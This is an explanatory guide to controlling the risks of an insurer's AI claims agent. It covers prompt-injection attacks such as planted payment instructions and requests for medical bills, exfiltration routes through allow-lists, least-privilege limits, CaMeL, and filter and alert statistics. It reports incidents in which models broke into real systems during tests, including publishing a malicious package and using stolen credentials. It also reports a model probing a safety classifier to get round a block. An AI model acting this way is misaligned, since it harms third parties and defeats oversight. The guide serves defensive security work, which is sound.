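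The restriction on files needs a different test. A tester can log in with the agent's account and try to open another customer's file directly. If the access system refuses, the refusal doesn't depend on how persuasive an email is, so a few well-chosen checks are more useful than hundreds of planted instructions. The testers should also run ordinary claims to check that the agent can still do its work, because staff who can't do their jobs under a control tend to ask for exceptions.

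The person who accepts the residual risk should see amounts and assumptions rather than a colour on a chart. For payments, the entry might give an expected loss of 1,400 euros a month, assuming 20 attacks, a 14% success rate and a clerk who catches nine in ten. The entry should also name that person and set a date for the next review. If the insurer finds 40 planted instructions in one month, that person can see that the assumption of 20 attacks was too low.

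### Failures too rare for the test

The person also accepts failures that the test was too small to find. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 ordinary emails through a copy of the agent and finds no oversteps. The rule of dividing three by the number of trials gives an upper estimate of 0.3%, so up to 30 such emails a month could still cause an overstep.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to learn more from a test that produced no failures. A model can answer the same input differently each time, so every input has some probability p of causing the failure, even if it didn't in a single try. They measure p for each test input, by repeated runs or from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, and look at how the highest values grow as they add more inputs.

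To do this they convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The constants a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one input in n will exceed. Extending the fitted line gives a forecast of that score for an n far larger than the test.

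This means that each tenfold increase in inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest email in 100 makes the agent overstep once in 10,000 runs, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 runs. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Another tenfold increase lowers it by a quarter again, to 5.2, so the riskiest of a month's 10,000 emails would cause an overstep in about 0.6% of runs. The riskiest of 100,000 emails would do so in about 2%.

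Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The forecasts are good enough to separate a remote possibility from a likely event, but too imprecise for setting a budget.

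The method assumes that the agent's inputs at work come from the same source as its test inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, so the method suits oversteps on ordinary mail far better than it suits fraud. It can also fail without an attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also show that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test lacks a rare kind of input. If one repair estimate in 5,000 comes from a foreign garage in a format that confuses the agent, a test of 1,000 estimates will probably contain none, and its scores will give no information about how the agent handles that format.

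Test results also depend on how a request is worded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Trying each request only once can also miss many failures. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was tried 10,000 times.

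Testing a thousand emails at 10,000 runs each would take ten million runs, which is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 20 by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference, but this requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have. Vendors also have trouble measuring rare behaviours. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of deployment can estimate how common a behaviour is, but becomes less precise once the behaviour is rare enough. For most deployers, the simple bound of 30 a month is the more honest number to give whoever signs off.

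### Published schemes

Several published schemes link risks to controls, so organisations don't have to work out the links themselves. None of the three below bases the choice of control on a measured attack rate.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which comes partly from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. An organisation using it lists what its agent can do, such as carry out business transactions or send official communications. A register links each capability to risks, and each risk to controls. The organisation then scores the impact and likelihood of each risk from one to five and drops those below a threshold it sets. Each control has one of three levels: mandatory, adaptable, or recommended only for high-risk systems. In one example, an agent that researches topics on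 the web starts with 38 risks. Ten remain after scoring, and these lead to 17 controls.

Khoo and colleagues give the research agent's risk of prompt injection from websites a likelihood of five out of five, because real cases exist and the attacker needs no access to the system. That is a judgement about attacks in general. The insurer could consider its 14% when picking a score, but the framework has no rule for converting a percentage into a score, and 14% and 90% might both be scored as five.

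*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) instead extends the idea of a bill of materials, a list of what a product contains, to what an agent is allowed to do. It calculates a risk score from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside, how long its memory lasts, and weaknesses in governance such as missing logs. Fixed rules then assign controls according to what drives the risk. For example, an agent that communicates with outsiders needs approval before sending messages and is given a list of permitted domains. For the claims agent, a clerk would have to read every reply to thousands of claimants, and the rules don't account for the cost of that work.

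When Dutta and Moharir rescored 13 open-source agents with a second formula, the two rankings were similar, but the labels, such as "moderate" or "high", agreed only 46% of the time. They recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first, not as a certificate. The score leaves out test results because, they argue, a benchmark measures behaviour under selected conditions, while a deployment team needs to know what a particular agent can reach. This is a good argument if the team assumes that attacks will succeed. A team that wants to minimise expected loss also needs to know how often attacks succeed, because two agents with identical permissions get the same score even if one resists almost every attack and the other almost none.

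Test results play a larger part in the lifecycle framework in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The framework has four risk tiers, from "low", where errors are easy to check, to "critical", where harm is irreversible. Before deployment, the organisation produces a red-team report. It may deploy the system only if no critical failure remains unresolved, the system meets set thresholds, and the responsible party has accepted the residual risks. But Syed and colleagues don't say what the thresholds should be, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework in practice.

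The tiers apply to whole deployments, which doesn't suit the claims agent. Managing financial accounts falls in the "high" tier, where harm is serious but recoverable. That describes the insurer's payments but not its customers' medical files. The insurer would do better to assign a tier to each action.

### A documented case

GOV.UK Chat is a rare case of an organisation publishing how a test changed its controls. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (July 2024), an internal decision record, explains that red-teaming had exposed problems that the team didn't believe it could fix by rewriting the chatbot's instructions. The team therefore added a second check, in which a language model examines each answer before the user sees it.

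The team considered several separate checks, one combined check, and a specially trained model. It chose the combined check because that had tested well and was faster and cheaper, and because the pilot had a deadline. The record also notes that the check could block good answers or let inappropriate ones through. The team accepted these risks partly because the pilot was closed and had few users.

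Later jailbreak testing led to a different kind of control. It showed that anyone who could read the chatbot's instructions would have a significant advantage in attacking it. The government's rules favour publishing source code, but the Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) records the decision to publish most of the code and keep the instructions private, even though this meant extra work for developers.

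The remaining steps are also documented. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 entry by DSIT, the responsible ministry, names the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. It describes further jailbreak tests with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and states that nobody can guarantee that every jailbreak attempt will fail. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot had two layers of checks, one on questions and one on answers, by the time the service prepared to open it to all users of the government's app.

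The service reports that its checks stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots. It doesn't give a success rate from before the July 2024 change, so outsiders can't tell how much of that result is due to the new check rather than to better models or unskilled attackers. The chatbot also only answers questions, so its team never had to decide which permissions to remove, whereas removing permissions gives the claims agent most of its protection.

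## Limiting what the system can reach and do

The insurer decided to let the agent open only the claim's file. Limits like this come before other controls because they hold even when the model is completely fooled. Stricter instructions or a filter make an attack less likely to work, but an attacker can keep rewording it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that defences that depend on the model can fail under persistent attack. An automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to make chatbots leak protected information. The strongest of these defences held for about 250 rounds and then failed. An output filter, which doesn't rely on the model to refuse, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

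In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objects to products that promise to catch 95% of injections, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. If the insurer receives 20 planted instructions a month, such a filter would let about one a month reach the model.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not restrict what the agent can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and a fuller account by Anthropic in September added a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no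 internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the security company's database.

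The false statement about the internet may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models had also discounted strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation keeps a model from reaching real systems whether it is mistaken or reckless.

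An AI system can cause harm through an open connection even when the connection is configured correctly. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. The agents could already do more than the testers intended, so they didn't need to escape.

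So the insurer should have a technician log in to the agent's machine and try to reach an outside address, rather than rely on a network diagram or an instruction like "pay only verified accounts". An agent can still get past a closed connection, as OpenAI's models did through a previously unknown software flaw, but that is much harder than using an open one.

### Which limit for which finding

The general principle is least privilege, which Microsoft applies to agents by restricting their functions and permissions to the minimum required for their purpose. A more recent post on Microsoft's developer blog narrows this to the minimum required for the current task. At the insurer, the narrower limit would give the agent access to one file per task, whereas its purpose covers every claim and would justify access to every file.

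**Narrower permissions** fix the problem when a test shows the agent using access the task didn't require, as in the file leak. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and system. When an email arrives, ordinary software could identify the claim and issue a key to that claim's file alone. It should also check that the sender is a party to the claim. Otherwise, a fraudster could quote someone else's claim number and receive the key to that person's file.

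**Read-only access** suits cases where testing showed that the agent changed or deleted something it only needed to read. If the agent's job includes writing, such as adding claim notes, the closest substitute is permission to add entries without overwriting existing ones. Neither control prevents leaks, because an agent that can read a file can still disclose it.

A restriction has to apply to the data itself, not just to one of the tools that can reach it. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the file reader blocked access to a protected file of passwords, but the model printed the file through the command line.

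**Transaction caps** are for actions that could cause harm but that the agent must still be able to take, such as payments. The insurer needs a daily cap as well as its limit of 5,000 euros per payment. Suppose payments to new accounts normally come to 15,000 euros a day. A daily cap of 20,000 euros would stop a burst of wrong payments after four payments of 5,000 euros. The cap has to be enforced by the payment system rather than by the agent's instructions.

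A spending cap also doesn't stop the wrong kind of payment if the amount is within the limit. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription to keep working. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

**Lists of permitted recipients and websites** are appropriate when a test shows data leaving the organisation. They are easy to get wrong, and Willison has collected several failures:

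- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to listed sites, but Anthropic's own was among them. Testers made the agent upload files there with an attacker's access key, so the files landed in the attacker's account.
- Salesforce's list included a web domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside sites, and loading those images could leak data.

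The insurer should therefore ask who can receive data at each permitted address, and remove outside images even from the agent's emails to staff.

An agent needs **separate credentials** when it has acted with somebody else's rights, as Amazon's Kiro did with an engineer's. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for each application to have its own access token with minimum privileges. The insurer can then cancel the agent's access without locking out a clerk, and can tell from its logs which of them made a payment. OpenAI adds that credentials should stay out of the text the model receives, so the model can't reveal them.

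**Isolation** is the remedy if the agent can run code or reach systems unrelated to its work. The claims agent could run on a machine that connects only to the mail, claims and payment systems. OpenAI warns that the software running an agent doesn't automatically isolate it.

**Restricting who may use the system** reduces the risk from jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is a user. RAND recommends that only authorised users have access to a model's interface. At the insurer, this could mean giving access only to claims handlers. This control does not protect against planted instructions, because the people who plant them do not log in to the system.

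### The three-part rule

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three.

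Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta's rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because its third property includes any change the agent can make. The payment attack steals money without sending out private data, so Meta's rule fits it better.

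The claims agent has all three properties:

| Property | Source at the insurer | What the insurer can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Anyone can send an email or an attachment | Very little, because reading claims is the job |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Customer files and the payment system | Access to one claim's file at a time |
| Acting or sending data out | Payments and emails | Which accounts and addresses can receive them |

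The control in the last row offers the best protection against the payment attack. The insurer can remove the account-number field from the payment tool. The agent then supplies only a claim number and an amount, and the payment software looks up the account in a register that the agent can't edit. Staff add an account to the register only after verifying it with the phone call the insurer has already planned.

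A forged estimate may still convince the agent that the garage has changed banks, but the agent has nowhere to enter the new account. It can only ask a clerk to update the register. The payment software thus enforces the phone call, although a fraudster may still deceive the clerk who makes it.

The register also doesn't stop a dishonest customer with a verified account from planting an instruction to pay an inflated claim. The payment software could prevent the overpayment by refusing any amount above what a clerk has approved for the claim.

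Emails are harder to restrict. Suppose the agent can open only the current claim's file and write only to the parties to that claim. A garage involved in the claim could still plant an instruction telling the agent to send it the customer's medical bills, and the limit on recipients wouldn't block that email. The insurer could allow only fixed templates without attachments when the agent emails garages. Meta's rule would still require a human to check any free-form message to a garage.

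Meta doesn't claim that an agent with only two of the properties is safe. The rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection, but not an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The claims agent could follow the rule and still pay a claim that a clerk had only asked about.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applied the same idea to a finished product. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, such as executives. Lockdown Mode became available to business customers in February 2026 and began rolling out to personal accounts in June.

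Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT blocks the last step of a data theft. A hidden instruction on a web page might tell ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's site, with the user's private data written into the address. The attacker then reads the data from the site's request log. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages, so the request never reaches the attacker.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the feature, the setting also disables:

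- deep research, which compiles reports from many sources;
- agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites;
- images retrieved from the web;
- file downloads for data analysis;
- network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor.

OpenAI enforces these restrictions by fixed rule, and it disabled any feature for which it couldn't give strong guarantees. Willison approves because no AI system has to decide whether a request is safe. A model making that decision might read the attacker's text and be fooled by it too. Willison also points out that the setting implies ChatGPT without it doesn't robustly protect against determined data theft.

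Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. An insurance clerk who wants help wording a letter would hardly notice the difference, but a colleague comparing current repair prices would have to work with old web pages.

Lockdown Mode also leaves some risks in place. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that change something unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result.

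### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text and act, but prevents the text from deciding which actions the agent takes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after seeing little progress for two and a half years.

CaMeL divides the work into three parts:

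1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that fixes which tools may run and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as an amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this against security policies before each use of a tool.

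A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that it can only alter a value, which is why the software tracks each value's source. For the claims agent, a policy could require the account number to come from the register. An account number taken from an estimate would then fail the check, even if the second model had extracted it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. But on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped design CaMeL.

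In the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent read untrusted text and included it in a message to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. An insurer could have this problem if it used one agent to summarise emails and another to make payments based on the summaries. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed instructions and data between agents separately, no attack succeeded. But the attacks came from a benchmark, and the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

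In tests by other teams, few attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it did poorly at their tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence, but its task-completion score was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90% on task completion. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), CaMeL required recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Between 1.0% and 1.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, but the agents completed only about 13% of their tasks even without attacks. Some of the tasks they failed might have failed without CaMeL too.

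How an organisation builds such a control also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. It found the same for Progent, which checks each action against permission rules, and Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Attacks probably still succeeded because a command line lets an agent take almost any action through a single tool, so rules about tools can restrict little. These findings apply only to the adaptations in that study.

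Progent did better in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where the tools had narrower functions. With Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. Without it, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application and 19% in banking. The paper notes that it tested only one weak adaptive attack on one weak model.

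Agents that operate a screen are a difficult case because the planning model can't see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes a program with branches for the situations it expects. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the design, the design completed 31 with one attempt at each task and 62 with five. Attackers could still influence which branch the agent followed, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

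The claims agent would face a similar problem, because CaMeL needs a trusted request to plan from and most of the agent's work begins with a stranger's email. The insurer could write a fixed plan for each of the agent's 20 kinds of task and let the second model choose among them. An attacker might then trigger the wrong plan, but couldn't create a new one. This would suit routine claims, but an email with three unrelated requests would probably have to go to a clerk.

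### Do tight limits remove the value of agents?

Many practitioners think such limits are too restrictive. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* argues that people don't yet appreciate how much the three-part rule restricts what agents can do. Office work routinely involves customer records, supplier documents and outgoing email, and an agent that can't combine them can't do much of that work alone. Even Willison has said he gets enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. Meta accepts that some desirable uses won't fit its rule, such as background tasks where human approval would be disruptive.

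OpenAI acknowledges that limits which obstruct legitimate work may push staff towards tools with less oversight. Its answer is to start with a clearly defined purpose and widen the agent's access as evidence accumulates that the limits work. When the system blocks a task, staff should be able to see which limit applied and what would justify an exception.

Test results so far don't show that better safeguards will make strict limits unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which none of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded with auto mode switched on. This is encouraging, but 72 scenarios without a successful attack are still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such safeguard could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like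 a normal part of its job.

The objection is strongest for agents whose work is hard to predict, such as those that write code or do open-ended research. It is weaker for the claims agent because only about 300 payments a month go to new accounts, so the register leaves most of its work unchanged. The insurer can estimate how much other limits would disrupt legitimate work by applying them to last month's log. If a list of permitted recipients would have blocked 150 legitimate emails, mostly to customers' solicitors, the insurer can set up a way to register solicitors before it switches the list on.

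## Monitoring and automatic blocking

The limits on the claims agent leave some attacks possible, because the agent needs certain permissions to do its job. For example, a garage involved in a claim can still ask the agent for the customer's medical bills, unless the insurer allows only fixed templates for emails to garages. To stop such an attack, the insurer has to recognise it in the incoming text or in what the agent does next.

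### The parts of a monitoring system

A monitoring system for an agent consists of a log, a filter on incoming content, a filter on outgoing actions, alerts, and a way to stop the agent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, point out that ordinary software usually fails with recognisable symptoms, while an attack on a language model may leave nothing obviously wrong. They therefore recommend logging every stage of the work, so that an investigator can trace a bad result to the text that caused it. For the claims agent, the log should contain:

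- the email as it arrived, and the text extracted from each attachment;
- every file the agent opened, even if it changed nothing;
- every tool it used, with the values it supplied and the result;
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the filters;
- each filter's verdict.

The software around the model should write the log, and the agent's account should have no permission to alter it. The insurer also has to restrict who can read the log, because it will contain copies of medical bills. The insurer can't rely on the model's written reasoning to explain an action, since recent models have become harder to monitor.

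A filter on incoming content checks text before the model acts on it. The simpler checks that Zhang and colleagues propose include counting invisible characters and confirming that a tool's output has the expected form. For example, a field meant to hold "yes" or "no" shouldn't contain a paragraph. They also suggest looking for commands where the system expects data. In one example, an email search returns a message claiming that the search failed and asking the agent to delete a folder. This check suits a database lookup, which should never return a command, but it would work badly on a claims inbox, where almost every legitimate email asks someone to pay, send or confirm something.

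A filter on outgoing actions checks each of the agent's actions before the software carries it out. The filter can be a fixed rule, such as refusing any payment above the approved amount, or a classifier, which is a program trained to sort actions into dangerous and harmless.

Each alert needs a named recipient and a deadline, because otherwise nobody has to act on it. The recipient also needs the power to stop the agent. At the insurer, they need to be able to cancel one action, freeze one claim, or revoke the agent's credentials. Revoking credentials works whatever the model does. When an agent can do serious damage in seconds, like the one that deleted a database and its backups, software has to trigger the stop. Clerks must be ready to take over when the agent is stopped, because nearly 500 emails arrive every working day.

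The agent shouldn't be able to run the filters itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a case in which a classifier wrongly blocked a code change proposed by an early version of the model. The model then ran the classifier on parts of the change to find out what was triggering the block and work around it. Attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A simple precaution is to raise an alert when the same task triggers several blocks in a row.

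### From a successful attack to a detection rule

Suppose the insurer's testers write a repair estimate that asks for the claimant's medical bills "to match the injuries to the damage", and the agent emails the bills to the garage. The insurer can turn this success into a detection rule in five steps:

1. Find in the log what distinguished the attack from ordinary work. Here, a medical document went to a garage.
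2. Write a rule for that difference. A rule that flags estimates containing the words "medical bills" would fail as soon as an attacker wrote "injury paperwork". A rule that applies to any medical document addressed to a garage doesn't depend on the wording.
3. Run the rule on the recorded attacks to see how many it catches, and on last month's log to see how many legitimate emails it would have stopped.
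4. Decide whether the rule blocks the email or only raises an alert, and who receives the alert.
5. Keep the attack as a permanent test case and rerun it whenever the system changes.

The test case should have a harmless counterpart, such as an email that sends a garage photographs of the damaged car. The system passes if it holds the medical bills, lets the photographs through, and delivers the alert to the clerk on duty. The test includes delivery because a rule can hold the right emails but send its alerts to the mailbox of someone who has left the organisation.

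Anthropic's models misbehaved on real websites in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company then built blocking tools and tested them against the cases it had described, and that the tools blocked all of them. Such tools should at least block the cases their developer knew about when building them, so the result is little evidence that they would block new kinds of misbehaviour.

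### What vendor filters add

The Opus 5 card gives attack success rates with and without Anthropic's filters. In coding and computer use, the company added only "probes", which check incoming content. In browsing it used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These results are for models with thinking switched on:

| Model and surface | Filters | Attempts that succeeded, without → with filters | Scenarios broken, without → with filters |
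|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browsing | Auto mode | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | Probes | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Mythos 5, coding | Probes | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |

For Opus 4.8, the filters reduced successful attacks from about 406 to one in browsing and from 200 to 143 in computer use. The card doesn't show whether the classifier on outgoing actions explains the difference, because it has no browsing results with probes alone. The attackers and the number of attempts also differed.

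The insurer also can't assume that its agent has these filters. Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products, and always in Claude Cowork, the product used for the browsing test. But the insurer built its own agent, so it should ask the vendor which filters, if any, apply to that agent.

In computer use, the probes stopped more than a quarter of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 without reducing the number of broken scenarios. This can happen because a single success breaks a scenario. Suppose 10% of attacks on a scenario succeed and the attacker makes 200 attempts, for an average of 20 successes. A filter that stops half of them leaves ten, and the scenario still breaks almost every time. With a filter that stops 90%, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 is still 87%. The filter would have to stop more than 96% of the successes before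 the scenario was more likely to hold than to break. Even a weak filter therefore lowers the success rate per attempt, but a filter has little effect on the number of broken scenarios unless it is very good.

The rise from seven to eight broken scenarios must come from differences between the two sets of runs, not from the probes helping the attacker, because a filter applied to the same recorded attempts could only have removed successes. Mythos 5's increase in coding, from eight to 11, probably has the same explanation, since it is based on about 35 successes in 8,000 attempts. Anthropic attributes a similar small increase in another computer-use result for Opus 5 to noise.

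The more useful measure depends on the harm. If each successful attack costs the insurer a limited sum, halving the attempt rate halves the loss. If even one leaked medical file is intolerable and the attacker can keep trying, the scenario count is more useful, and by that measure the probes did not help Opus 4.8 in computer use.

### Two filters and independence

Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. More generally,

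P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that get past one filter may also be hard for the other. If the second filter misses 40% of the attacks that get past the first, 2% get past both, which is eight times as many. If it misses all of them, the second filter blocks no additional attacks.

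Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That is a good reason to expect some independence, but outsiders can't check how much there is because the injection results don't include how many attacks each layer stopped.

Two filters can fail together even if they work at different points. "Please include the medical bills" is a normal sentence in a claims email, and attaching a medical bill is a normal action for the claims agent, so two classifiers that look for suspicious content might well pass both. A fixed rule against sending medical documents to garages fails for different reasons, such as someone filing a bill under the wrong heading. The insurer would therefore probably gain more from combining a classifier with such a rule than from buying a second classifier.

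An organisation can measure how much its filters' failures overlap by running each test attack against each filter separately. Suppose 20 of 400 attacks get past the incoming filter. If the outgoing filter stops 19 of those, the failures look close to independent. If it stops only 12, eight attacks get past both filters, which is 2% of the total.

### False alarms

Suppose a filter catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Of the insurer's 10,000 monthly emails, 20 are hostile and 9,980 are honest. The filter raises 19 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 16% of its alerts are real. Most alerts are false, even with this low error rate, because honest emails outnumber hostile ones by 499 to one.

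If h is the share of emails that are hostile, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of honest emails that it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Filter catches 99% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
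| Filter wrongly flags 5% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 2 hostile emails a month | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 190 hostile emails a month | 181 | 98 | 65% |

Flagging fewer honest emails greatly raises the share of alerts that are real attacks, while catching more attacks hardly changes it. Vendors tend to advertise the catch rate. Anthropic's tables, for example, show how many attacks succeeded despite the filters, but not how often the filters flagged harmless content. The insurer can measure its own filter's false alarm rate by running a few thousand old emails through it.

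If each alert takes staff ten minutes, 119 alerts take about 20 hours a month. At 40 euros an hour, that costs about 800 euros, or 42 euros for each hostile email caught. This is worth paying if the hostile emails are payment attacks, which cost the insurer an average of 700 euros each without the phone call to new recipients and 70 euros with it. But the work grows with the number of checks. If the filter examines five items per email, counting attachments and customer files, it makes 50,000 checks and raises about 500 false alerts a month. These would take more than 80 hours, about half of a full-time job, and staff who see mostly false alerts may start to dismiss them unread.

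A larger share of a filter's alerts are real when attacks make up more of what it checks. If all 20 hostile emails used the payment attack, 2.8 of the 300 monthly payments to new accounts would be wrong. An equally accurate filter that checked only those 300 payments would raise about six alerts a month, and nearly half would be real.

Checking flagged items a second time also reduces false alerts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this kind of search through about 481 million records of model runs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. If the insurer added a second check that kept 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, staff would receive about 18 true alerts and ten false ones.

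Requiring both filters to flag an email before it is blocked reduces protection slightly, because an attack gets through if either filter misses it. If each filter can block on its own, an attack has to get past both, but more legitimate emails are blocked by mistake. If an organisation receives 10,000 legitimate emails a month, two independent filters that each wrongly flag 1% of them would block about 200.

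### Blocking or alerting

If the filter blocks every email it flags, about 100 honest customers a month wait for a clerk. If it only raises alerts, the agent keeps processing the 19 hostile emails while the alerts wait to be read. The choice depends on whether the insurer can undo the agent's action after someone reads the alert, and on how much harm a wrong block does.

Emails with medical documents should therefore wait until a clerk releases them. An alert may be enough for payments because they are held for one day. An alert is also enough for a suspicious claim note, as long as nobody makes a payment based on the note before someone checks the alert.

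As an option between blocking and alerting, the software can also withdraw the agent's permission to pay or to send attachments while the agent works on a flagged email. The agent can still file the photographs and draft a reply for a clerk. A false alarm then causes only a short delay, so the insurer can use a more sensitive filter, which catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

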